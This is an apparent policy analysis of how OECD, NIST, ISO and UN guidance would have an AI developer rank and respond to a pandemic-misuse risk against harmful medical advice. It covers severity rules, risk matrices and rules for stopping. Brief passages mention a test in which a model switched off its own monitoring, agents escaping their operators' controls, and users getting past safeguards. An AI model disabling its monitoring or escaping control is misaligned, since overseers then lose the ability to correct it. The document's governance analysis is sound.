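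Annex A.5 has four controls for impact assessment, covering the process, its documentation, effects on individuals and groups, and effects on societies. A company may leave out an Annex A control if it gives its reasons, but it must meet clause 6.1.4 to conform to the standard. If it left out the detailed control on societal effects, an auditor would still expect its impact assessment to cover societies.

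ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out such an assessment but sets no requirements that an auditor could certify against. The OECD cites it only in the Step 2 table, which refers companies to clause 5.8, on actual and potential impacts.

ISO designed the assessment for one AI system at a time, which suits Risk B. The developer can describe the people who ask the chat assistant about their medicines, the benefits they get and the ways an answer could hurt them. For Risk A, the developer would have to list everyone alive as an affected party. The format also works poorly further down the value chain. A hospital that uses the model to book appointments will assess the booking tool and would have no good reason to list a pandemic as a risk, so if the developer does not record that risk, probably nobody will.

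### Evidence from past incidents

One objection is that if companies find risks by looking at incidents, complaints and lawsuits, they cannot find a harm without precedent until it happens, which would be too late for Risk A. NIST's plans give this objection some support. NIST intends to add to the list of risks in its separate profile for generative AI, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints, as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks".

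The objection is too strong as a description of the OECD's process as a whole. The MNE Guidelines recommend that companies developing new technology anticipate its adverse impacts, and several of the examples in the AI guidance require no earlier incident:

| Provision | Place in the process | What it could reveal about Risk A |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction of AI systems | Step 2.1, scoping | Whether the model becomes more dangerous alongside other tools, such as software for designing proteins |
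| Risks during development and before release | Step 2.2, closer assessment | Whether a thief or an employee could use the model without its safeguards |
| Adversarial robustness testing | Step 2.2, closer assessment | How easily a user can get past the safeguards |
| Red teaming | Step 3, mitigation | Whether the model helps someone through steps where they would otherwise fail |
| Risk foresight exercises | Step 3, box on release | Scenarios that nobody has reported |

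The order of these provisions weakens them. Only the provision on interaction between systems is part of the scoping exercise, which decides what goes on the list. The two provisions in Step 2.2 come after scoping, and the OECD recommends starting the closer assessment with the most significant risks already found.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is the most promising of the five for Risk A. The OECD places it under mitigation and recommends it "where commensurate with the risk". This is circular for an unprecedented harm, because the developer needs the red-teaming results to know how large the risk is. A company that has judged biological misuse to be negligible could skip a test that might prove it wrong.

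The OECD offers a way out of this circle because it intends the steps to run at the same time and inform one another. In Step 4, it also suggests that companies look for risks they have missed. A developer could run broad tests early, including on subjects it does not expect to cause trouble, and add whatever it finds to the list. This is realistic for a frontier developer with specialist staff, but much less so for a small company that modifies someone else's model.

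The OECD gives foresight exercises one line, although they seem like the most direct answer to the objection. The line comes at the end of a list of non-technical measures for companies releasing generative AI, which have already built the model by that stage. The OECD does not describe what such an exercise involves or who should take part.

The OECD's glossary makes a more useful distinction between AI incidents and AI hazards. An incident leads to harm, while a hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, and it can arise while a system is still in development. Someone who spent weeks trying to get instructions for a pathogen out of the model and then gave up would not have caused an incident, but the attempt could count as a hazard. So could a test in which a model switched off its own monitoring. A developer that recorded hazards as carefully as complaints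 would have evidence about Risk A and loss of control before anyone was hurt.

This helps only with catastrophes that give some warning, and only if someone recognises it. That can be hard, because a person planning to grow a virus may ask the model many of the same questions as a student revising for a microbiology exam.

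## How severity is weighed against likelihood

Once the hypothetical developer has listed both the pandemic (Risk A) and the bad medical advice (Risk B), it has to decide which gets money and staff first. Under the 2018 RBC Guidance, severity counts for more than likelihood when human rights are at stake. Under the OECD AI Guidance, the developer considers severity and likelihood together and uses its own judgement. Companies that follow NIST or ISO 31000 often multiply severity by likelihood. These approaches can rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

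### Severity first

In 2018 the OECD recommended that a company unable to address every impact at once should rank them by severity and likelihood. This general rule covers bribery, the environment, consumer interests and the OECD's other subjects. But for human rights, the OECD made severity "the predominant factor in prioritising responses". Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how far it reaches) and irremediable character (any limit on restoring people or the environment to their earlier state). An impact can be severe because of just one of these.

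The OECD illustrates the rule with a case that resembles Risk A. A power facility may prioritize measures against natural disasters because a disaster could kill people, even though it is less likely than other harms.

The severity rule is the same as Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company that has to set priorities should first prevent and mitigate the impacts that are most severe or that could not be remedied after a delay. According to the official commentary, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24* reproduces, a company judges severity relative to the other human rights impacts it has found.

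Governments have added little to this. Global NAPs, a website that follows national action plans on business and human rights, reviewed the plans of 19 countries and has since archived the review. Only Norway's plan mentioned the principle, and the Norwegian government mainly wanted companies to give reasons for their priorities.

The UN human rights office took a firmer position in its 2012 interpretive guide. It accepts that standard risk management treats probability as a main factor alongside severity, but rejects this approach for human rights, where a low probability "alone cannot justify reducing the priority of efforts to mitigate the risk". A company that wants to wait should consider whether it could still remedy the harm later, which would be impossible after a death.

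It is less clear how strictly to apply the rule. On a strict reading, a company ranks its impacts by severity and uses probability only to order those that are equally severe. On a looser reading, severity has more weight, but a big enough difference in probability can still reverse the order. The UN guide supports both readings. Its checklist includes whether a company's systems treat a severe potential impact as a priority "regardless of its probability", but according to its glossary, probability may help to set the order "in some circumstances". The OECD's wording ("predominant", and "may be prioritised" in the power facility example) fits the looser reading better.

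### Which risks the severity rule covers

The severity rule applies only to human rights risks. Risk A easily qualifies because the international human rights treaties include the rights to life and health, and the UN office gives harm to these rights as an example of a self-evidently severe impact. Most catastrophes that people worry about would also qualify because they would kill on a large scale.

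Some catastrophic harms would not be classed as human rights harms. If an AI system helped to destroy an ecosystem in a place where few people live, the harm would be severe and perhaps permanent, but the developer would class it as environmental, and likelihood would count fully. Lasting damage to a country's institutions is harder to classify, because the developer would first have to work out whose rights it affects and how.

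The developer could record Risk B as a threat to the right to health or as a matter of consumer interests, for which the OECD's suggested indicators include the effect on health and safety and the number of consumers affected. If it chose consumer interests, its list would contain one risk under the severity rule and one under the general rule. The OECD explains how to rank human rights impacts against each other, but not against consumer impacts.

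Suppose the developer treats both as human rights risks. A death from a wrong dose is as grave and irreversible as a death from a pathogen, so the two risks differ in severity only in scope, the number of people affected. A developer that recorded severity only as low, medium or high would have to rate both as high. It could then use likelihood to break the tie, rank the medical advice first and claim to have followed even the strict version of the rule. The severity rule puts Risk A first only if the company records severity in enough detail to tell dozens of deaths from millions.

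### The OECD's approach for AI

The OECD explains how to rank AI risks mainly in Box 2.2, which sets out the risk-based approach; Step 2.4, which tells companies to prioritise; and Table 2.3, which lists the factors. In Box 2.2 the OECD treats the significance of an impact as a function of its likelihood and severity, a definition taken from the 2018 text. It adds that likelihood is "interlinked with" the severity factors and that companies should consider them together. Table 2.3 accordingly gives equal standing to scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood, with a column for each.

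The examples in the severity columns are serious but far smaller than a pandemic. They include AI that sets prison sentences, data centres that drain a local water supply, a welfare system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families, and a chatbot that recommends self-harm. A company could use them to place Risk B fairly easily, but it would have to extrapolate a long way to place Risk A.

Box 2.2 also covers a system with some risks that are unlikely but very severe and others that are very likely but less severe, as in the choice between Risk A and Risk B. The OECD expects the developer to show that it is considering and monitoring both kinds. The developer must also have processes to respond to the risk it "considers most significant at that time".

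This leaves the decision to the developer, though the OECD asks for a credible process with targets and deadlines, and recommends consulting stakeholders and publishing the reasons for the ranking. A developer that explained its ranking would probably satisfy Box 2.2 whether it put Risk A or Risk B first.

The duty to respond is also narrower than the duty to monitor. On a literal reading, a developer that ranked Risk B first would need response processes for the medical advice but could limit itself to monitoring biological misuse. Monitoring suits errors that recur, but the useful response to a pandemic comes before it starts.

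The words "at that time" help if companies take them seriously. A new model with better biology skills can change the probability of Risk A within a day of its release, so the developer should repeat the ranking for each model rather than wait for the annual review.

### Using the two OECD texts together

The severity rule does not appear in Box 2.2, Step 2.4 or Table 2.3. It is also missing from the OECD's glossary entry on assessing risk, under which companies again prioritise by severity and likelihood, with no exception for human rights. The tables of related provisions would not lead a reader to the rule either, because for the first three steps they cite UN Guiding Principles 15 to 19 but not Principle 24.

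However, the OECD intends companies to use the AI guidance with the 2018 text. The AI guidance takes its definition of significance from that text and refers readers to it for a detailed explanation of how a company can be involved in harm. According to the 2018 annex, the greater weight on severity comes from the MNE Guidelines. Since the AI guidance is meant to help companies apply those Guidelines, the rule still holds even though the AI guidance leaves it out.

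Read together, the two texts give the developer less freedom than Box 2.2 suggests. It still has to decide which risk is most significant, but when both are human rights risks it should decide mainly on severity, so Risk A should normally come first. Someone complaining to a National Contact Point about a developer that had neglected biological misuse could make this argument. The developer could give the weaker, though not absurd, reply that it had followed the guidance written for its own industry, which includes an example on this point but no rule that severity takes priority.

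Because of this omission, a compliance officer who works only from the AI guidance may never come across the rule. The OECD could have prevented this by adding one sentence to Box 2.2.

The AI guidance does give severity more weight than likelihood at a later stage. Box 2.6, on tailoring risk management to a company's circumstances, bases the proportionate level of effort on the context, the company's size, its involvement in the harm and the severity of the harm, but not on likelihood. This may be an oversight, since in 2018 the OECD wanted measures to match both severity and likelihood. Under the current wording, though, a developer could rank Risk A low because it is unlikely and still have to put a large effort into addressing it because it is severe.

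### Probability times magnitude

NIST combines likelihood and magnitude in its definition of risk without specifying how, and under ISO 31000 each organisation chooses its own criteria. Multiplying likelihood by magnitude is the obvious choice, and a risk register with a column for each encourages it.

The product of severity and likelihood depends on how the company measures severity. If it counts deaths, the product is the expected number of deaths, meaning the average over many imagined years. If it counts its own losses, which ISO 31000 allows, the product can be very different.

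### The two risks in numbers

The figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the developer's staff estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. They also estimate a 90% chance each year that the model's medical advice kills 50 people and, for simplicity, a 10% chance that it kills nobody.

- **Risk A:** 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
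- **Risk B:** 0.9 × 50 = 45 expected deaths a year

Measured this way, Risk A is about 22 times as large as Risk B, although in almost any given year it kills nobody.

Now suppose the developer counts only its own money. It is worth $50 billion and would lose everything in a pandemic, so Risk A costs it an expected $5 million a year. If each death from bad advice leads to a $2 million settlement, Risk B costs it $90 million a year. The same calculation now makes Risk B 18 times as large as Risk A.

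Many companies would not calculate either figure. They would rate each risk from 1 to 5 on two scales and multiply the ratings. Here is one such register:

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | None (injuries only) |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | 10 to 99 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | 100 to 999 |
| 5 | Above 80% | 1,000 or more |

Multiplying likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 5, gives Risk A, the pandemic, a score of 1 × 5 = 5 and Risk B a score of 5 × 3 = 15. The highest possible score is 25, so the pandemic ranks low. It ties with any risk that is almost certain to happen but will kill nobody (5 × 1).

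The next table keeps Risk B fixed and changes only the probability of the pandemic. The last column uses the strict reading of the severity rule.

| Yearly chance of Risk A | Expected deaths from Risk A | Register score for Risk A | First by expected deaths | First on the register | First by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2,000,000 | 15 | A | Tie | A |
| 1 in 50 | 200,000 | 10 | A | B | A |
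| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | A | B | A |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 5 | B | B | A |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 5 | B | B | A |

Expected deaths rank the pandemic (Risk A) below the medical advice if the pandemic's probability is less than 45 ÷ 10,000,000, or 4.5 in a million. The severity rule always ranks the pandemic first, because 10 million deaths are more than 50 whatever the odds. The register would rank the pandemic above the medical advice only if the pandemic were more likely than not.

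Nobody could know the probability of Risk A this precisely, and honest estimates might fall on either side of 4.5 in a million. But this uncertainty doesn't necessarily lower the risk's priority. If the staff thought 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion were equally plausible, the average would be about 1 in 20,000, or 500 expected deaths a year. The average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so the developer would need to be fairly confident that the risk was tiny before ranking it below Risk B.

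### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

A grid of likelihood and severity ratings like this one is called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and noted that there was little rigorous evidence that they improve decisions, despite their popularity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

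The register in the example has three faults that matter for catastrophes, one of which is that it caps severity scores. The top band covers anything from 1,000 deaths upwards, so an industrial accident that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills 10 million both get a 5. Real scales have similar caps. The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table*, which officials use to rate the possible effects of AI systems, has five levels from "insignificant" to "severe". An official who rated a very bad failure in one public service as "severe" could not rate a national disaster any higher.

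The bands are also too wide. A 0.9% chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance both rate 1, although the first is 90 times the second. Combined with the cap, this puts very different risks in the same cell. For example, a 0.9% chance of 10 million deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both score 5, although the first means 90,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 0.1 expected deaths a year. Cox calls this effect range compression.

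The third is that multiplying the ratings is not the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. A severity rating of 5 does not mean that a harm is five times as bad as one rated 1, because the numbers only put the bands in order. On this register, going from 50 deaths to 10 million raises the severity rating from 3 to 5, while going from a 1 in 10,000 chance to 90% raises the likelihood rating from 1 to 5. The first change is a factor of 200,000 and the second a factor of 9,000, yet the second has much more effect on the score.

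These faults are worst when the rare risks are severe and the common ones are mild. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that a company would do better to rank its risks at random. Risk A and Risk B fit his description, and so would any register that lists catastrophes alongside everyday complaints.

Later writers have taken up the criticism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's article about fuel leaks rated under a US military safety standard, in which the matrix ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. The paper also promotes a rival quantitative tool that its authors were developing, but the ranking error follows from arithmetic and does not depend on that tool.

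A better-designed matrix would remove some errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix agrees with a quantitative ranking. One is that every risk in a red cell (the highest priority) must be larger than every risk in a green cell (the lowest). Cox proved that a matrix meeting this condition cannot have red cells in its lowest likelihood column, because that column includes probabilities close to zero. Each of its cells therefore contains some risks with almost no expected harm, which are smaller than some risks in green cells.

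A developer that wants a consistent matrix cannot rate a catastrophic risk such as the pandemic as red while "below 1%" is the lowest likelihood band. If it marks the cell red anyway, it also gives top priority to a one in a billion chance of 1,000 deaths. The developer can instead split the lowest band several times, which moves the pandemic out of the bottom column, or rank the pandemic separately, outside the matrix.

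Another repair is to make each step on both scales a factor of ten and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. Ten million deaths is 10⁷ and a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so Risk A scores 7 − 4 = 3. Risk B scores about 1.65 by the same method. These scores are the base-10 logarithms of the expected deaths (1,000 and 45), so they rank the risks in the same order. The severity scale would need about ten bands to reach the world's population, which is more than most committees are used to.

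A company can also rate each risk at several levels of severity. MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030, and each expert divided 100 points among the levels. For Risk B, an expert might put most of the points on the lower levels and one or two on the top one, to cover the chance that the same wrong answer reaches millions of people before anyone notices. A single cell can't show both outcomes. MIT FutureTech's top level is still open to the cap problem, though, and its published averages hide how far the experts disagreed.

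### Why companies score anyway

Companies have reasons to keep using the risk matrix despite its mathematical flaws. It gets people to discuss the same risks in the same terms, and that discussion may be more useful than the rating. A matrix takes an afternoon to complete and directors can read it at a glance, whereas a proper estimate of Risk A might take a specialist team months and still be little better than a guess.

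Scoring risks with real quantities is easier to defend than scoring them with ratings. Staff have to write down a probability, which colleagues can challenge. Each death counts equally, whether it happens in a pandemic or at home after an AI system gives a wrong answer about painkillers. When new evidence arrives, the company can change one number and see whether the ranking of risks changes, which is hard to do with a rule that ignores probability.

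Scoring by expected deaths would also have prevented the worst mistake in the example, which gave the pandemic the same score as a harm that kills nobody. The register's bands caused that mistake, not the idea of combining likelihood with severity. Companies that want to protect against catastrophes can therefore keep scoring risks, though many would have to give up the five-by-five grid.

### How far to take severity

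The main objection to a pure severity rule is that it sets no limit on how unlikely a top-ranked risk can be. Suppose someone on the developer's staff imagines a pathogen with a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll is 0.008 deaths a year, yet on the strict reading this scenario ranks above Risk A, and Risk B drops to third place. Staff could add any number of similar scenarios above Risk B, while about 45 people a year die from bad medical advice that the developer knows how to improve.

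Using expected deaths does not solve this completely. At a probability of one in a million, the same scenario would still account for 8,000 expected deaths a year and outrank Risk A, based on a number that nobody could check. Only the capped register avoids this problem, because it gives every catastrophe the same score of 5, however many people it would kill.

Human rights specialists have an answer to part of the objection. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2026), a chapter of a commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, treats Principle 24 as an alternative to balancing, in which a company decides which harms to address first without weighing one person's rights against another's. The UN office similarly describes the principle as a way of sequencing responses. The company remains accountable for every impact, including those it addresses last.

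This works well if the company can finish with the first item and move on. The UN office expects it to turn to the next most severe impacts "as soon as the most severe impacts are addressed". But a developer can't eliminate Risk A, because the chance of misuse never falls to zero while the model is available. So "addressed" has to mean something like having working safeguards that the developer keeps testing. If it meant eliminated, the developer would never get to the medical advice.

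Two other parts of the OECD's process protect Risk B from neglect. The OECD expects a company to stop and remedy actual harm whatever its priorities, so once the advice has hurt someone, the developer can't delay a remedy because it ranks the pandemic risk higher. The foreseeability test in Step 2.1 would also exclude most invented scenarios.

The case for prioritising severity is strongest when probability is hardest to estimate. Any estimate of Risk A's probability is a judgement by people whose employer would prefer a low number. Chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million feel much the same to most people, but in the example the choice between them decides which risk comes first. The number of possible deaths is also uncertain, but a low estimate of deaths is harder to justify. A developer that underestimates Risk A may not discover the error until the pandemic starts.

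For a frontier developer, the most defensible approach is probably to apply the severity rule to risks that pass the foreseeability test, then check the resulting ranking against estimates of expected deaths. If the two rankings differed, staff would have to explain which number they doubted. The developer should also keep severe risks out of any ranking based on multiplying severity and likelihood ratings.

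Even a correct ranking of risks does not show how to divide the budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that spending a first $1 million on biological safeguards cuts the probability of Risk A from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, which prevents 100 expected deaths a year. Spending the same sum on checking answers about medicines halves the deaths from Risk B, which prevents 22.5. The first million should go to biological safeguards. But if a second million spent there would cut the probability by only 1 in a million, it would prevent 10 expected deaths, and the developer should spend it on checking answers about medicines. Like the severity rule, the categories in a matrix contain no information on what the money would achieve, which is why Cox argues that a company cannot allocate resources well from them.

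## Risk tolerance and the rule for stopping

After ranking its risks, the hypothetical developer still has to decide how much of each one to accept. It could put the pandemic (Risk A) first, work hard on it for a year and still release a model that is too dangerous. NIST, ISO and the OECD largely let the company set this limit. NIST and the OECD also describe when a company should stop developing and deploying a system, but only NIST's description includes catastrophic risk.

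### Who sets the limit

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and it does not prescribe a level. A company should first follow any laws, regulations or sector guidelines that already cover the risk. Where there are none, NIST expects the company to define a "reasonable" tolerance of its own, but does not explain what would make one unreasonable. In January 2023 a developer would have found few such rules or guidelines on biological misuse of AI models, although some later codes and laws contain fixed thresholds.

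The definition works best for losses that the company itself would bear. Many young companies run a much greater risk of bankruptcy than 1 in 10,000 a year, the invented probability of Risk A in the earlier example. A developer that treated the pandemic as one more threat to its business would find that probability easy to accept. The people who would die in the pandemic have no share in the developer's objectives. NIST recognises that communities and policymakers can influence tolerances. In its section on trustworthiness, it recommends that "a broad set of interested parties" inform the decision to deploy, though the company still makes that decision.

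The risks that companies separately choose to tolerate also add up. If five developers each accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the public would face a chance of about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 1 in 200 over a decade. NIST's 2021 concept paper recommended managing the aggregate of such risks but did not say who would add them up, and under version 1.0 of its framework each organisation sets its own tolerance.

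NIST acknowledges that, as long as the difficulties of specifying AI risk tolerances remain unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Risk A is a good candidate for such a context.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about procedure, because it requires the company to set its own risk criteria (clause 6.1.1) and managers to approve the remaining risk (clause 6.1.3). An auditor can therefore ask to see the criteria and the approval, but would have little basis in the standard for objecting that the criteria were too lax. The approval still has some value, because a manager who must sign off on the remaining chance of a pandemic may ask harder questions than a committee reviewing a spreadsheet.

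Step 1.1 of the OECD AI Guidance suggests setting "risk-tolerance thresholds" to help sort severity and likelihood into low, medium and high. The thresholds then guide the response or trigger deeper due diligence. Crossing one leads to more work but does not by itself rule out a release. A careful developer could still use them well, for example by deciding that any risk of mass death triggers outside testing, however unlikely the staff think it is.

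The OECD's process has no step for accepting a risk. But in Step 4 the OECD suggests checking whether risks that the company assessed earlier "are no longer acceptable", which presupposes that the company once found them acceptable.

### A standard of improvement

The OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement" (Box 2.6). It does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once, and encourages them to improve their systems and processes over time. NIST similarly warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because companies cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying.

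This is sensible for Risk B. If the service gave harmful advice half as often as it did last year, patients would be safer while the developer kept working on it.

For Risk A, improvement is a weak test. Suppose better safeguards cut the yearly chance of the pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The developer has halved its largest risk, but the expected toll is still 5,000 deaths a year, and one failure would kill 10 million people. That progress doesn't settle whether anyone should release the model. The developer needs to set a risk limit before seeing the test results, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever risk remains.

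### Two sentences on stopping

NIST's rule for stopping is one sentence in section 1.2.3 of the framework, on prioritising risks. (The web edition numbers the section 1.1.3.) The OECD's counterpart is the seventh practical example under "Responsible deployment" in Step 3.1. Side by side, the main parts are:

| Part of the sentence | NIST | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | None |
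| Harm about to happen | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | "significant adverse impacts are imminent" |
| Harm under way | "severe harms are actually occurring" | "severe harms are actually occurring" |
| Possible catastrophe | "catastrophic risks are present" | None |
| Strength of the advice | Development and deployment "should cease" | "it is important to cease" both |
| Manner | "in a safe manner" | "in a responsible manner" |
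| Duration | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" |

The wording is so close that the OECD almost certainly adapted NIST's sentence. The OECD version even has a stray dash where NIST closes its list of examples. The OECD cites no source for the sentence and does not comment on the missing phrase. Only the working drafts could show whether the OECD text ever included it.

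The OECD version leaves out NIST's general condition of unacceptable risk, and this matters as much as the missing phrase. NIST introduces its three situations with "such as", so they are examples of unacceptable risk, not a complete list. A developer could find Risk A unacceptable under NIST's sentence even without the word "catastrophic". The OECD rule covers only the two remaining situations.

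NIST's sentence is easy to miss, though, because it is in the introductory part of the framework, outside the Govern, Map, Measure and Manage functions. A company could work through all 72 subcategories without reading it. The nearest subcategory, Manage 1.1, is about deciding whether development or deployment should proceed, and it does not mention catastrophe. The OECD's Step 3 table does not point to the sentence either, because its NIST row cites only parts of the four functions.

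### When is a catastrophic risk "present"?

NIST does not define "catastrophic" or explain when such a risk is present. It almost certainly did not mean that any chance of a catastrophe is enough, because developers would then have to stop work on every capable general-purpose model, and NIST itself warns against trying to eliminate risk.

A more plausible reading applies the general condition, under which a developer should stop when a catastrophic risk reaches an unacceptable level and resume only when it can manage the risk sufficiently. This brings back the problem of tolerance, because the developer decides what is unacceptable and what counts as sufficient, so one with a high tolerance might never stop.

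Even so, the sentence changes who has to produce the evidence. Because NIST lists catastrophic risks among its examples of unacceptable risks, a developer that finds one should hold the system back and then show that its safeguards work. Without that example, the developer could go ahead unless someone showed that harm was close. Nobody can measure the probability of Risk A well, so whichever side has to produce the evidence will often lose the argument.

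Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* understates the rule with its wording that stopping "may be more appropriate" than attempting mitigation when a company uncovers significant risks. NIST says the company "should" stop, and it treats the stop as a pause for getting the risk under control, so mitigation continues.

### The two risks under the two sentences

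Suppose the developer tests a new model before release, and testers with some laboratory training use it to complete steps that similar testers fail without it. Nobody has tried to make a pathogen with the model.

Under NIST's sentence, the developer has good reason to treat a catastrophic risk as present, so it should stop developing and deploying the model until its safeguards hold. Under the OECD's sentence it has no such reason, because the pandemic is neither imminent nor occurring. The pandemic would become imminent in the last weeks before someone released the pathogen. Switching off the model then would save nobody, because the developer probably would not know about the coming release and the person would already have the answers they needed.

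Risk B, in the earlier example, is that the model's medical advice kills 50 people in most years. A death is a severe harm, so the OECD's sentence, read literally, calls for withdrawing the chat assistant because of this risk, yet it does not apply to the pandemic. Most companies would avoid withdrawing the assistant by arguing that they were already managing the errors sufficiently, and they might be right for a service that also helps many patients. The rule is still odd, because it applies more readily to a known, correctable harm than to an irreversible one.

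A developer following the OECD guidance cannot ignore the test results. The main text of Step 3.1 calls for plans to prevent and mitigate potential impacts, and in Box 2.4 the OECD expects a company that would contribute to a harm to cease or prevent its contribution. Someone could reasonably argue that if no safeguard works, the developer can prevent its contribution only by withholding the model. That argument takes several steps and depends on how the developer is involved in a customer's crime. An employee who wanted to delay a launch could make it, but would find NIST's single sentence easier to present to a chief executive.

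The OECD's narrower wording has some merit. Outsiders can check whether harm is occurring, while a company can argue indefinitely over whether a catastrophic risk is present. A rule that applied to every advanced model might also lose its force. But the OECD could have dealt with these problems by saying which test results should lead to a pause, which would have been more useful than either sentence.

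Stopping can cause harm too. Hospitals may depend on the model by the time its developer decides to withdraw it, which is presumably why both sentences refer to the manner of stopping. The OECD recognises that some activities are hard to cease because of long-term contracts, public services or reliance on a business partner. It suggests that such companies write a roadmap for ceasing over time and consider explaining publicly why it is taking so long. For Risk A, a slow exit leaves the danger in place, so the developer should plan the withdrawal in advance, before customers come to rely on the model.

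### Smaller models, staged release and suspension

The OECD has several measures for severe risks that do not depend on harm being close. They are among the most useful parts of Step 3 for Risk A, but the wording is mostly optional:

| Measure | How the OECD puts it |
|---|---|
| Training a smaller or weaker model | Companies "could consider" it |
| Securing model weights | One of eight items introduced by "for example" |
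| Releasing the system gradually | "Consider measures to" do so |
| Suspending the system | Among actions that "could be used" against misuse |
| Releasing it again after a suspension | "There should be a high bar" |

The OECD describes all of these as practical examples that are neither an exhaustive checklist nor appropriate for every situation. A developer could skip any of them and still claim to follow the guidance if it had other credible plans for preventing harm.

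The OECD's first measure, incremental scaling, is meant for a company that doubts the safety of its planned model. The developer trains a smaller model first so it can study its behavior before training a larger one. This is one of the few places where the OECD addresses danger before a model exists. The OECD does not say how the developer should judge its own confidence. A small model's failure on laboratory questions is also only partial evidence that a larger one would fail.

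Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters and account bans, so most other safeguards against Risk A depend on keeping the weights secure. The OECD covers this in three words, alongside recommendations for an insider threat programme and cybersecurity protections. It does not distinguish between keeping out an amateur hacker and keeping out a foreign intelligence service, which would cost very different amounts.

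On gradual release, the OECD cites Solaiman (2023), which arranges access to generative models along a gradient from fully closed, through staged release, to fully open and downloadable. The developer might begin with a few hundred vetted users, then widen access "as evidence about risks emerges". Gradual release works well for Risk B because a thousand users asking about their medicines will soon expose common errors.

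Staged release provides much less evidence about Risk A. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to make a pathogen. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that person, so a trial without incident is almost guaranteed and is very weak evidence of safety. Staged release still helps by limiting who can reach the model while specialists test it. The OECD also suggests collecting information about customers' identities and restricting some capabilities, so that the developer could, for example, give detailed virology answers only to verified laboratories.

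A rule for ceasing deployment has almost no effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, because other people then hold copies that the developer cannot recall. The OECD notes that licence terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems and that every level of access has trade-offs, but it does not recommend against open release when a severe risk is unresolved.

The OECD considers having a response plan before release essential to preventing risks. The plan could set out which scenarios would lead the company to change or withdraw a deployment, which signs would trigger action, who decides, and how binding these protocols are. This plan is probably the best place in the OECD process for a firm limit on Risk A, although the company chooses whether the limit is binding.

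Box 2.13, on suspension, has the firmest wording. The OECD recommends extensive testing before a suspended system returns, ideally with outsiders involved, and "a high bar" for a model that is "demonstrably capable of producing adverse impacts". If no fix is good enough, the company should consider alternatives such as retiring the model or coordinating with governments and other companies.

The condition in Box 2.13 fits Risk A better than the stopping sentence does, because it depends on what the model can do and does not require anyone to have been harmed. The developer's test result would meet it. But this high standard applies only to a model that the company has already suspended, and the OECD states no standard for the first release of the same model with the same test result. The OECD could have closed much of the gap with NIST by applying the standard to every release.

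### NIST's revision

NIST's revision of the framework may change its side of the comparison. NIST had not committed to a full review this soon. In the 2023 edition, it expected one by 2028, with formal input from the AI community. It also planned to number minor changes 1.1, 1.2 and so on, and to change the first digit only for major revisions, so the new version's number will be an early sign of how much has changed.

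NIST does not appear to have published a draft by late October 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the stopping sentence will be kept. Version 1.0, which contains the sentence, remains the current text. The White House's instruction to remove three subjects from the framework does not concern catastrophic risk, so it gives NIST no reason to delete or keep the sentence.

*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote in February to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. They expected "targeted modifications" and urged officials to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. NIST could do this and still drop the stopping sentence, which isn't part of any of the four functions.

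A recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST has accordingly renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated 30 September 2026), but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. It also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

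While the revision continues, NIST has issued other guidance on stopping. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices for rapidly blocking or terminating an agent's activity, and for assessing risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment. Under these practices, a developer should start or resume only when its leadership is satisfied.

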